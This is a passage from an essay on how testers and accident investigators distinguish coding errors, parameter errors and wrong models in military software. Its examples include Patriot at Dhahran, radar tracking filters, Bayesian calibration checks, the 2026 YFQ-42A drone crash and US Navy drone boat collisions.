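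A test range can also mislead, because it only imitates combat. Slayton gives three differences. Testers control how targets behave, though in nine of 80 launches from 2002 to 2007 the target failed or didn't behave as planned. Crews on the range know to within a few hours when the target will come, whereas in the 1991 war Patriot ran for days and its clock error built up. Combat zones also contain friendly aircraft, which testers keep away from the range for safety.

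Slayton argues that the same missile-defence software can pass on the range and fail in battle because operating conditions have changed. *Machine Failing* cites her as showing that missile defences need "vastly different software settings" for field tests and real use, but her article is about conditions, not settings. She concludes that only combat can prove a missile defence. That seems slightly too strong, since an army could reproduce some combat conditions by leaving a battery switched on for two weeks and flying friendly aircraft past it with the launchers disabled. An enemy missile that nobody has seen would be much harder to reproduce.

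### What a series of clean trials proves

As with random tests of a program, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which this chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent, because if the true rate were higher, 300 trials would all succeed less than one time in 20. According to Slayton, THAAD, another US missile defence, had by 2014 hit all 11 of its test targets since 2005. For so few tests, the exact formula is more accurate than 3/n, and it gives a bound of 24 per cent.

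Testing can't practically confirm very low failure rates. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues write in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018) that weapons with explosive or other energetic materials typically must have less than a one-in-a-million or one-in-10-million chance of catastrophic failure. Confirming the first figure would take three million trials without a failure, and the second would take 30 million, so engineers rely on analysis instead. But the analysis also depends on a model, which can be wrong. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

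The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Before the 1991 war, Patriot had intercepted six targets on a test range. If it hadn't missed any, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate was 39 per cent. Slayton, relying on an analysis of video footage, says Patriot missed at least 28 of 29 Scuds during the war. That figure is disputed, but even the Army's final claim of 59 per cent success implies a failure rate of 41 per cent, which is above that bound. Iraq's missiles didn't behave like the test targets, so the bound didn't apply to them.

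Even when conditions haven't changed since testing, a large number of clean trials can be weak evidence about how a system handles rare situations. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. If we count each trip as a clean trial, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate is 0.006 per cent, or about one in 17,000 trips. Suppose that on one trip in 10,000 somebody crossed the road close in front of the car, away from a crosswalk. The 50,000 trips would then include only five such encounters, and five clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent.

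To correct for this, testers would need to know how often each condition occurs in use. Sparrow and colleagues argue that for autonomous systems these frequencies are likely to be unknown, even without an adversary. An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for the rare condition that defeats the system and then creating it. Sparrow and colleagues recommend searching for the situations in which the system does badly, instead of relying on a random sample. An improvising opponent also does this. The number of failures found in such a search doesn't measure how often the system will fail in service.

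The trials may not be independent. If ten identical drones each fly the same course 30 times in the same weather, testers can record 300 flights without a failure. They may learn little more about whether the model is wrong than they would from one flight, because every drone has the same program and meets the same conditions. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, so a condition missing from those 300 flights could bring down all ten drones at once.

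## How can one set of tests show which of the two is at fault?

When a tracking program loses a missile, a coding error and a wrong model look the same from outside, because either one makes the program search in the wrong place. Testers can tell them apart by running the program on two kinds of data.

Testers start with data generated from the program's own assumptions. If the program assumes that targets fly almost straight and that the sensor error is about 10 metres, the simulated targets and sensor behave that way. This data can't expose a wrong model, because the model matches it by construction. If the program fails, the fault must therefore be in the code.

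Once the program passes, the testers run both it and a reference implementation on the same recordings from real sensors. If only the original program fails, the code is still the likely cause. If both fail in the same way, the testers should suspect the model, which the two programs share.

### A tracker that expects nearly constant velocity

A simple radar tracker is enough to show how this works. It is an *alpha-beta filter*, a simplified form of the Kalman filter, which is the standard method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement. The radar measures the target's position once a second, and for each coordinate the tracker repeats four steps:

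Predicted position = last position + last velocity × 1 second

Residual = measured position − predicted position

New position = predicted position + 0.4 × residual

New velocity = last velocity + 0.10 × residual ÷ 1 second

The numbers 0.4 and 0.10 are the gains, which determine how far each measurement moves the estimates. They depend on two assumptions about the world. The sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the target keeps a constant velocity apart from small random accelerations. Blair (1992), in *Fixed-Gain, Two-Stage Estimators for Tracking Maneuvering Targets*, a US Navy report, gives the formulas that connect the gains to these assumptions. With α for the first gain, β for the second and T for the interval between scans, they are:

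β = 2(2 − α) − 4√(1 − α) = 3.2 − 4√0.6 ≈ 0.10

Random acceleration = sensor noise × β ÷ (T² × √(1 − α)) ≈ 1.3 metres per second squared

If both assumptions are true, the Kalman equations also give the spread of the residuals:

Standard deviation of the residual = sensor noise ÷ √(1 − α) = 10 ÷ √0.6 ≈ 13 metres

Suppose the tracker ignores any echo more than three standard deviations from the prediction. Its gate then extends about 39 metres either way.

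### What a turn and a clock error do to it

Now suppose a target approaches at 2,000 metres per second and turns at 3 g, a sideways acceleration of 29.4 metres per second squared. Without sensor noise, the turn has carried it 15 metres to the side by the first scan, which is still inside the gate. By the second scan it is 51 metres from its predicted position, and the tracker ignores it.

A wider gate would keep the target in view, but the tracker would still lag behind. To keep up, its velocity estimate has to change by 29.4 metres per second every second, and each scan changes it by only a tenth of the residual. The residual therefore grows until the two are equal:

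Steady residual = acceleration × T² ÷ β = 29.4 × 1² ÷ 0.10 ≈ 290 metres

The lag is proportional to the acceleration and does not depend on sensor noise. *Effects of target's acceleration on alpha-beta tracking filters* (1990), a Virginia Tech study, found a similar result for the fire-control filters of the Navy's Aegis cruisers. It simulated an incoming target that accelerated at 1 to 6 g for five seconds. The error in the velocity estimate grew linearly with the acceleration and depended little on noise or range, although both affected it below 1 g. In the worked example, five seconds at 3 g would make the velocity estimate lag by almost 100 metres per second.

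The coding error is the clock error from the 1991 Patriot failure, which makes every interval the program calculates slightly too long. After 100 hours of running, the discrepancy is 0.34 seconds, so a tracker that starts with the correct velocity of 2,000 metres per second makes its first prediction about 690 metres too far along the path. One minute after a restart, the first prediction is only about 11 centimetres too far.

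The table shows what each fault does in each test.

| Test | Effect of the missing turn | Effect of the clock error |
|---|---|---|
| Self-generated data, 1 minute after a restart | None, because simulated targets never turn sharply | Too small to notice |
| Self-generated data, clock at 100 hours | None | Tracker loses the target at the first prediction |
| Recording of a 3 g turn, 1 minute after a restart | Tracker loses the target on the second scan of the turn | Too small to notice |
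| Recording of a 3 g turn, clock at 100 hours | Same as after 1 minute | Tracker loses the target before the turn begins |
| Comparison with a reference implementation, 1 minute after a restart | Both programs lose the target alike | Predictions differ by 11 centimetres |
| Comparison with a reference implementation, clock at 100 hours | Both programs lose the target alike | Predictions differ by 690 metres |

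The comparison with a reference implementation can catch the clock error after only a minute. By then the error has shifted the prediction by 11 centimetres, which is too little to see in the residuals because of sensor noise. But both programs receive identical measurements, noise included, so their predictions should differ only by rounding. Testers who allow a difference of a few centimetres would see the fault within that minute, while those who allow a metre would need about nine minutes of running.

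The direction of the residual is another clue, because a turn moves the target sideways, whereas a wrong time interval shifts the prediction along the path. In *Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications*, Forsling, Julier and Hendeby (2024) keep directional information by collecting the residuals in a matrix instead of reducing them to one number. They use the matrix to detect targets that don't move as the tracker assumes.

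### When a wrong number or a bad sensor is to blame

If both programs fail in the same way, the model's structure may still be right but one of its numbers wrong. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel, 2026) simulates a system that tracks drones with a 5G network's radio signals. One version of the tracker couldn't measure height and had to assume it. When the assumed height was 15 metres for a drone flying at 55 metres, the typical error in one horizontal direction rose from 7.3 to 33.7 metres. Because the assumed height was too low, the tracker had to place the drone farther away horizontally to match the measured distance.

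A second program that assumed the same height would make the same mistake. Testers can try other heights to find out whether this is a parameter error. If one height works for every drone, they need only correct the number. If drones fly at many heights, no single value will work, and the tracker has to estimate height as part of its model. Gurung and colleagues built two versions that estimate height this way.

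One of those versions also shows how to check the sensor. It measured the drone's elevation with a taller antenna array, and its height estimate settled at about 49 metres instead of 55 in all five runs. The other version calculated the height using a second transmitter and settled very near the true value. Since both used the same kind of tracking filter, Gurung and colleagues traced the error to the elevation measurement. They suspect its calibration, though a coding error in the measurement routine might look the same. Testing that routine with angles from a known target would help to show which is at fault.

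### Are the residuals the right size?

A lost track is obvious, but many faults only make the residuals somewhat too large. The usual test for this is a chi-squared check, in which testers square each residual and divide the square by the tracker's predicted variance. In the example, that variance is 10² ÷ 0.6, or about 167 square metres. The result, called the normalised squared residual, should average 1 if the assumptions are true and the code follows them.

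The average will differ a little from 1 by chance. The sum of 100 independent normalised squares follows a chi-squared distribution with 100 degrees of freedom and lies between 74.2 and 129.6 in 95 per cent of cases, so the average over 100 scans should lie between about 0.74 and 1.30. A higher average means that the tracker is overconfident, and a lower one means that it allows for more error than there is (Chen, Heckman and colleagues, *Weak in the NEES?*, 2018).

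The check is much more sensitive than the gate. A steady acceleration, divided by the assumed random acceleration of 1.3 metres per second squared, gives the number of standard deviations by which the residual shifts. A 3 g turn therefore shifts it by about 22 standard deviations and raises the average to about 500, if the tester has switched the gate off. A steady acceleration of 0.07 g throughout the 100 scans, added to the random ones, would bring the expected average to the upper limit, but the gate wouldn't exclude the target until the acceleration reached about 0.4 g.

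When testers know the true position and velocity, they can apply the same check to the tracker's errors in estimating them. Chen and colleagues note that this requires a simulation or a second measuring system, whereas the residual check needs only the sensor data. Self-generated data always include the true values, so testers should run both checks on them. Chen and colleagues also describe simulators that imitate the real system as closely as possible, including features the tracker leaves out. These are good for judging performance, but a failure in one could come from either the code or the model. Testing the code alone requires a simulator that uses the tracker's own assumptions.

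The fixed gains are right only after the tracker has settled. Blair gives a schedule of larger gains for the start of a track, and with these settings the first gain falls to 0.4 on the ninth scan. Testers who forget this might mistake the first few residuals for signs of a coding error.

A tracker can fail the check on real data even if its model doesn't need repair. Forsling and colleagues remark that the assumed motion "almost always deviates" from the target's true motion, so nearly any tracker will fail on a long enough recording. Testers therefore need to set a tolerance beforehand, as they must when checking a simulator.

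### The same two steps in statistics

Statisticians have developed a similar procedure for programs that perform Bayesian inference. Such a program starts with a *prior*, the plausibility of each value of an unknown quantity before anyone sees the data. It combines the prior with the data to produce a *posterior*, the plausibility of each value afterwards. A strange posterior may come from a mistake in the code or from a model that doesn't suit the data.

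*Simulation-based calibration* tests the code. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe it as a loop:

- Draw a true value from the prior.
- Simulate data from that value, using the model's own assumptions.
- Run the program on the data and take, say, 100 samples from its posterior.
- Count how many of the samples are smaller than the true value.

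If the program is correct, every count from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Talts and colleagues plot the counts from thousands of repetitions as a histogram, which should be flat. A hump in the middle means the program's posteriors are too wide on average, and peaks at both ends usually mean they are too narrow. A slope means they are biased in one direction. In one experiment, they simulated a quantity with a standard deviation of 10, but the program used a prior with a standard deviation of 1. The histogram was U-shaped, as expected when posteriors are too narrow.

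A single simulated dataset would not be enough, because correct code can miss the true value by chance. Code that wrongly assumes ten times the variance can seem to succeed because its posterior is wide enough to include almost any value. In an example from Talts and colleagues, the correct program appears to miss by just over two standard deviations. They seem to have used the variance of 0.5 as the standard deviation, which should be 0.71, so the miss is about 1.5 standard deviations. A slightly more extreme dataset would still make their point.

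They write that this calibration is "limited exclusively to the computational aspect" of an analysis. To test the model, they recommend *posterior predictive checks*, in which the statistician fits the model to the real data, uses the fitted model to generate new datasets, and looks for differences between these and the real data. A tester could likewise fit the radar tracker to a recorded flight and simulate many flights from the result. None of the simulated flights would contain a 3 g turn, so a recording that did would stand out. The residual check on recorded data is similar, since it compares each new measurement with what the tracker predicted one second earlier.

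The rule that only the code can fail on self-generated data has an exception. Many programs use an approximation because the exact calculation would take too long. Talts and colleagues tested one such method on a simple linear regression and found it strongly biased, although the model was correct and there were no programming mistakes. This bias counts as a coding error if the specification asked for the exact answer, but not if it asked for the approximation. The tracker in the example avoids the problem because its calculation is exact once it has settled, but trackers that handle curved geometry often approximate.

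*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns that fitting a large model repeatedly takes a lot of computing. A tracker, however, needs only a few multiplications per scan, so there is little excuse for not running it on thousands of simulated flights.

### Errors that cancel

Two errors can cancel each other out, so a test may miss both. Patriot's truncated clock constant did almost no harm while every time conversion used it, so a test of tracking alone would have passed for years.

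The tracker can also cancel an error by itself. Two hours after a restart, the clock error puts the first prediction about 14 metres too far ahead, well inside the gate. The tracker then lowers its velocity estimate, which after about a dozen scans is 14 metres per second too low. The low velocity multiplied by the long interval gives the right distance, so the residuals look normal. Even with the first scans included, the expected average of 100 normalised squares is only about 1.15, which passes the check.

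The estimated velocity is still wrong by nearly six times the standard deviation the tracker calculates for it. An interceptor aimed ten seconds ahead with that velocity and a correct clock would be off by about 140 metres. Self-generated data would reveal the fault only if the testers compared the estimated velocity with the true one. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) makes the general point that a check's sensitivity depends on which quantities are tested.

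### Noise settings that hide a wrong model

Engineers often adjust a tracker's noise settings until the residuals pass the check. *Real-time Estimator of Actuator Control and Health (REACH)* (2026), a study of a soft robot modelled on an eel, uses the average normalised residual to do this. It is a sensible way to find a noise level that nobody can measure directly. But Chen and colleagues also mention "fudge factor" noise, which engineers add to cope with errors in the model. Adding it can make a wrong model look right.

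Suppose an engineer raises the random acceleration in the radar tracker from 1.3 to 29.4 metres per second squared. The gains become about 0.90 and 0.93, the gate widens to about 95 metres, and a 3 g turn now shifts the residual by only one standard deviation. On straight flight the average normalised square falls to about 0.48, because the tracker allows for turns that don't happen. During a turn it is about 1.48. If the target spends half the recording turning, the two averages combine to about 0.98, which looks nearly perfect.

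Testers can avoid this mistake by averaging the errors for straight flight and for turns separately. They should also check what the change makes worse. In straight flight, sensor noise would now make the velocity estimate vary by about 12 metres per second, up from 1.3. Blair calls this a conflict between good noise reduction and good tracking through manoeuvres. His solution changes the structure of the model by adding a second filter, which estimates acceleration and corrects the first filter when it detects a manoeuvre.

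The gate also distorts the check. If the program logs only the echoes it accepted, a 3 g turn adds one normal-looking residual of about 15 metres, and the echoes after it are not logged. The average residual therefore stays close to normal even though the program has lost the target.

Throwing away the largest residuals makes the rest look too small, even when the target doesn't turn. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) calculates the effect for a tracker with two coordinates and a gate that accepts 95 per cent of genuine echoes. The average normalised square should be 2 but comes out at 1.69. If the program also picks the nearer of two acceptable echoes, the average falls to 0.91. In a simulation, a tracker that adjusted its own noise setting from such residuals settled at about 80 per cent of the true value. With a correction for the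 gate, it came within about 4 per cent. In the one-coordinate example, the three-standard-deviation gate lowers the average by less than 3 per cent, so the missing echoes matter much more there than the distorted average.

### Shared mistakes and conditions that never arise

A reference implementation may contain the same coding error as the original. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together far more often than expected by chance, so a shared failure doesn't prove that the model is wrong. Running the reference on the self-generated data as well helps separate the two causes. If both programs pass on that data but lose the same turning target, a shared coding error is a much less likely explanation. The two teams also shouldn't share parts, because if both trackers call the same faulty clock routine, their outputs will agree perfectly despite the error.

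The most serious weakness is that self-generated data may never reach the condition that triggers the fault. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem. Ordinary simulation-based calibration tests a program on data that the prior makes plausible, which may be far from the data actually collected. The paper's version tests whether the program works near the observed data. A radar tester could similarly start the simulated flights from positions and speeds in real recordings.

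Simulating targets from the tracker's model wouldn't find the clock error, because the model describes positions, velocities and noise but not the time since the last restart. A tester could simulate a million targets without ever changing the clock count. Tests, including replays of recorded data, also have to vary the state of the machine, including its clock, its free memory and the number of targets it is already tracking.

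During GAO's investigation, its staff intercepted simulated Scuds at the Army's Patriot Software Test Facility in Huntsville. With the software that Alpha Battery was running, such a session would probably have gone well for most of a day unless someone had set the clock forward.

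## How do investigators classify a failure after an accident?

Investigators can seldom repeat an accident, so they must work out from documents and recordings which fault caused it. In 2015 Ladkin tried to do this for the Patriot battery's failure at Dhahran. He found two faults in how its program handled time, but found no way to rank them by causal reasoning alone.

### Two faults at Dhahran

One fault, which GAO had described, was the inaccurate conversion of clock time into seconds. The other was the use of the time since start-up, four days earlier, to predict where a missile would be a moment later. Martyn Thomas, a contributor to a system safety mailing list, drew attention to this second fault by asking why the computer needed that time. It could have used the time since the start of the current radar scan, which never grows large enough for the lost digits to matter.

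Ladkin's method, Why-Because Analysis, relies on a *counterfactual test*. One event is a necessary cause of another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first. To apply the test, an analyst imagines a world without the first event but otherwise as close as possible to what occurred. The Patriot program could have used either kind of time and converted it well or badly, which makes four combinations. Only the actual combination, time since start-up converted badly, puts the range gate in the wrong place. Repairing either fault would have kept the gate on the Scud, so both are necessary causes. The result is only yes or no, so it can't show that one fault mattered more.

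Ladkin concludes that any ranking has to come from software engineering, but his analysis already relies on judgements about good engineering when he decides what counts as a cause. Strictly, the test applies only to things that happened, and an accurate conversion did not happen. He counts an omission as a cause if a professional norm required the missing step. In his view, competent programmers always represent a quantity in a form that suits the calculation, so the bad conversion counts as a cause. He expects that Thomas would claim a similar norm against using time since start-up.

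A missing limit on running time is another candidate. GAO's report suggests that nobody meant Patriot to run for days, but Ladkin notes that it doesn't specify whether the requirements set a limit. If crews had obeyed an eight-hour limit, the gate would have stayed close enough, so the missing limit passes the test too. How to classify the failure then depends on the requirements, which aren't public. If they set a limit and the battery exceeded it, the failure was partly an operator mistake. If they called for continuous running, the program didn't meet them, so the failure was a coding error. If they didn't address running time, the designers had relied on an unstated assumption about how armies use Patriot, and that assumption is part of the built-in model. "Coding error" is probably still the best single label, given Skeel's account of the missing subroutine calls.

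The test has the opposite weakness when either of two faults alone would have caused the failure. Suppose a radar tracker has a clock error and also can't follow sharp turns, and it loses a missile that turns sharply. Repairing the clock alone would not have saved the track, and neither would improving the model of turns alone, so the test implies that neither fault caused the loss. An analyst can avoid this error by considering both repairs together, but only after suspecting both faults.

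### The loss of a YFQ-42A in April 2026

The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed jet that General Atomics builds for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, a planned fleet of drones that fly alongside crewed fighters and take directions from their pilots. On 6 April 2026, one crashed shortly after take-off from the company's airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt. In its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), General Atomics declined to speculate about the cause.

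On 21 May, General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reported that a safety review had traced the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft" and that the company had changed the software. The quoted phrase could describe a coding error, a parameter error or a wrong model.

An aircraft's centre of gravity is the average position of its parts, weighted by their mass. Take an invented aircraft that weighs 3,000 kilograms empty, with its centre of gravity 5.0 metres behind the nose. It carries 1,000 kilograms of fuel in a tank centred 5.4 metres behind the nose:

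Centre of gravity = (3,000 × 5.0 + 1,000 × 5.4) ÷ 4,000 = 5.1 metres

An autopilot could get this wrong by 10 centimetres in any of these ways:

- The specification gives the right formula, but the program multiplies the fuel by the empty aircraft's position instead of the tank's. It calculates 5.0 metres because of a coding error.
- The program follows the formula, but somebody has entered 5.0 metres as the position of the tank. It calculates 5.0 metres because of a parameter error.
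- The formula and the numbers are right for fuel at rest, but as the aircraft accelerates the fuel surges 40 centimetres towards the back of the tank. The program calculates 5.1 metres when the true value is 5.2, because the model is wrong.

In each case the aircraft is heavier towards the tail than the autopilot's calculation allows for. The lift on this aircraft is about 39,000 newtons, so a 10-centimetre error in the centre of gravity leaves about 3,900 newton-metres of unbalanced turning force. With a plausible moment of inertia of 10,000 kilogram square metres, the nose would begin to pitch up, gaining 22 degrees per second every second until the autopilot corrected it. Just after take-off, the aircraft has very little height in which to make that correction.

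The best public clue to the real fault comes from David Alexander, the president of General Atomics' aircraft division, who said the problem was in a new autopilot for fighter-like manoeuvres that had made only about 43 flights (Trimble, 2026, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). The company's standard autopilot has flown nearly 700,000 sorties, but on drones that don't manoeuvre hard, so its record is poor evidence about the new one. If 42 of the new autopilot's 43 flights came before the crash and went well, they were still compatible with a crash rate of up to 7 per cent.

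The new autopilot uses non-linear inversion. It contains equations for how the aircraft responds to its controls, and it solves them backwards to find the control movements that will produce a desired motion. Weight and centre of gravity normally appear in such equations, so an error in either can affect every command. Alexander also told Trimble that the limits protecting the aircraft have to be scaled with speed, and that this part "gets really complicated". He may have been describing the autopilot in general rather than the fault. But if the fault was in the scaling, the autopilot may have had the right weight and calculated the wrong command from it. The public therefore can't be sure which quantity was wrong.

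A few records would narrow the diagnosis:

| Record | Coding error | Parameter error | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification compared with the code | They disagree | They agree | They agree |
| Stored numbers compared with measurements of the aircraft and its fuel | They agree | They disagree | They agree |
| Recorded flight compared with a prediction from corrected code and numbers | They agree | They agree | They disagree |
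| What the repair changed | The code | A stored number | The specification, and then the code |

The description of the repair would be the easiest to publish, since General Atomics already knows what it changed. Its announcement used the term "software remediation", which covers all three cases because a file of stored numbers is also software.

No official accident report on the YFQ-42A seems to have come out by early October 2026, and the Air Force often publishes nothing from its investigations. *Spangdahlem* (2026), a guide to the procedure by the news agency dpa, explains that an interim board spends a day or two securing evidence, and a safety board then looks for causes in recordings, logs and witness statements. The safety board's report normally stays inside the Air Force. In August 2026 the Air Force released a report on a Reaper drone lost almost a year earlier, according to Air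 Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026), so dpa seems to be mistaken in saying that the service's legal branch has posted no public extracts since January 2025. If a report on the YFQ-42A takes as long, it would appear around March 2027, if the Air Force publishes one at all.

Even a public report might leave some doubt about the cause of an accident. The board that investigated the forced landing of a crewed OA-1K in October 2025 identified the cause "by a preponderance of the evidence", according to Air Force Special Operations Command's *AFSOC releases OA-1K Accident Investigation Board report*. This standard requires only that the cause be more likely than not.

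### When two programs each do what they should

The US Navy's accidents with drone boats in 2025 are even harder to classify because they involved software from more than one supplier. On 23 June, support boats were towing uncrewed speedboats built by BlackSea Technologies out of a Californian harbour for a test. The drones' engines were in neutral and their autonomy mode was off, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled...* (2026). One drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. A Navy command confirmed to DefenseScoop that an unmanned vehicle under tow had overturned a support boat, but gave no cause in the published part of its statement.

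In July, a drone boat built by Saronic stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a BlackSea boat hit the stalled boat from the side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water.

Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reported in August 2025 that both accidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. This explanation came from one anonymous person with direct knowledge, and the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) quotes a more specific explanation for the June accident, that somebody sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

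The command seems to have been an operator mistake, but that doesn't explain why a boat under tow obeyed it. The mistake would have been harmless if the software had ignored engine commands during the tow. Perhaps nobody wrote that requirement, or perhaps the software failed to meet it.

When two programs fail to communicate, each may still meet its own specification. Suppose the autonomy software sends a brief engine command at start-up to test the link, and its specification assumes that the boat ignores commands until somebody switches autonomy on. The onboard software carries out every valid engine command, and its specification assumes that the autonomy software sends commands only when it is in charge. Both programs pass their tests, but when somebody starts the autonomy software during a tow, the test command makes the boat move off. This is a common way for two sound programs to fail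 together, though nobody has reported that it happened in California.

The classification depends on where the investigator draws the boundary of the system. Each program is part of the other's outside world, and both specifications contain a false assumption about that world. An investigator who examines the programs separately will therefore find a wrong model. But if the Navy also has a specification for the whole boat that requires the engine to stay off under tow, the combined software violated it. At that level, the failure meets the definition of a coding error, even though no programmer wrote a faulty line.

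Many of these failures would be easier to classify with an interface specification, which states what messages the programs exchange and when. A program that violates the specification has a coding error. Engineers could also check on paper whether two specifications are compatible. They would write each one in the form "if the other program does this, ours does that", then check whether the other specification guarantees each condition. In the invented case, neither condition is guaranteed, so the engineers would find the fault before anyone launched a boat.

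### Do most accidents come from requirements?

Nancy Leveson claims that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, but the passage that egdaylight quotes includes no count to support this.

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined errors that engineers found during late testing of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. She classified 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related because they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. For each error, she asked what was wrong with the program, what human mistake had led to it, and which of the project's working practices had made that mistake likely.

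An investigator who looked only at the programs would blame the code for many of these errors. In 52 per cent of the Voyager cases and 47 per cent of the Galileo cases, the software had the necessary function but didn't follow the functional requirements. In others it left out an operation, often a check on whether the incoming data were reasonable. Some faults were wrong values in a condition or limit, which are close to parameter errors, and 73 per cent of these were safety-related. The rest were faults in how the software interacted with other parts of the spacecraft.

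The human mistake behind the great majority of interface faults was poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers. The other faults arose mainly because somebody had not recognised or understood a requirement. Nearly half of the safety-related errors in this second group involved requirements that nobody had identified. Lutz concludes that safety-related errors tend to begin in inadequate requirements, while other errors more often begin in the design phase.

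This supports Leveson's emphasis on requirements, but not her claim of "virtually all". A programmer who misunderstands a correct requirement will write a program that breaks it. An investigator who examines only the program will record this as a coding error, but one who also asks what the programmer misunderstood will record a requirements problem. If the requirement described the world accurately, no model was wrong. Investigators can also call nearly any failure a requirements failure in hindsight, by writing a requirement that would have ruled it out. For Dhahran, that requirement would be "the system shall track a Scud after 100 hours of running".

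Testing also affects the count, because it removes coding errors before a system enters service. Suppose a new system contains 90 coding errors and 10 wrong assumptions. Tests against the specification remove 99 per cent of the coding errors and none of the wrong assumptions:

Coding errors left: 90 × 0.01 = 0.9

Wrong assumptions left: 10

Share of remaining faults that are wrong assumptions: 10 ÷ 10.9 ≈ 92 per cent

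If every remaining fault is equally likely to cause an accident, Leveson's claim is nearly true of this system's accidents, even though the programmers made nine coding errors for every wrong assumption. The claim is therefore no reason to test code less. Engineers found the errors Lutz studied during integration and system tests, after earlier tests had presumably removed the simpler slips but before the spacecraft had flown. Some gaps in requirements last until service. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, studied seven spacecraft for which engineers changed the software requirements after something went wrong in flight.

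Counts of causes also depend on how far investigators looked. In a paper on spacecraft accidents, Leveson complains that investigators implicated the software in several official reports but never examined how it was developed. Readers of such a report can't tell whether the programmers or the requirements were at fault.

The evidence is thinner for military systems, and secrecy limits what the public sees. Outsiders know the details of Dhahran because a congressional subcommittee asked GAO to investigate, and about the boat collision because someone gave Reuters a video. It isn't clear which way this biases the sample. Shooting down an ally's aircraft is hard to hide, whereas a contractor can fix a bug without telling anyone. But a company may be more willing to announce a bug it has fixed than a wrong assumption that runs through its whole design. Flawed requirements probably do cause most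 serious software-related accidents in service, but nobody has a reliable percentage for autonomous weapons.

### Repair, grounding and liability

The Air Force acted on the YFQ-42A diagnosis and cleared the aircraft to fly again in May. By 18 June it had awarded production contracts to General Atomics and to Anduril, which builds the rival YFQ-44A (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). If the fault was a slip in the code or a wrong number, correcting it and repeating the existing tests may well be enough. If the model was wrong, the correction may cover only the situation that caused the crash. Both aircraft are meant to carry out strikes (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026, *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*), and releasing a weapon instantly changes the weight and usually the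 centre of gravity. An autopilot that allowed only for fuel burning off gradually could pass every take-off test and still fail when the aircraft releases a weapon.

Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* quotes Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, as saying that the response to the crash "validates our approach" of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. A crash in the desert is certainly better than one in combat, but the approach works only if the repair fixes the actual fault, and outsiders can't yet judge whether it did.

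How investigators classify a failure also affects how long a fleet stays grounded. After a T-38 training jet crashed in Alabama on 12 May, the Air Force grounded the type from 19 to 28 May, until it had inspection procedures. AVweb's *Missed Maintenance Check Cited in T-38 Accident* reports that investigators blamed a loose attachment in the tail and a missed maintenance check. Mechanics can inspect each aircraft for a loose part and release those that pass, but a fault in shared software is present in every aircraft. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, explain that software is particularly prone to common mode failure, in which one cause disables several components at once.

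A parameter error may affect only one aircraft, if each has its own file of weights. If a coding error has a known trigger, the system may still be usable with restrictions, as Patriot would have been with regular restarts. Restrictions can also work for a wrong model, but only if investigators know where the assumption stops being true. The Air Force kept flying the YFQ-44A during the six-week pause in YFQ-42A flights, which is one advantage of buying from two companies. That advantage would be smaller if both aircraft used the same mission autonomy software, the separate program that chooses manoeuvres and directs the autopilot.

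In American courts, the distinction can decide whether a contractor has to pay. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from liability for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about that the government did not. A contractor would probably lose this protection if a coding error made the program depart from its specification, but may keep it if the program correctly implemented a wrong model in a specification the government approved. Contractors therefore have a financial reason to prefer a diagnosis of a wrong model after an accident.

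A customer can act before the cause of a failure is established. Reuters reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of autonomy software, after the July boat collision. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause of the accidents, and L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

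## Does the distinction hold when the model is learned from data?

Investigators classify a failure by comparing the program with its specification. They can't do this in the usual way for a neural network that recognises tanks, because nobody wrote a specification of what a tank looks like. The network learned its model from a large collection of labelled pictures.

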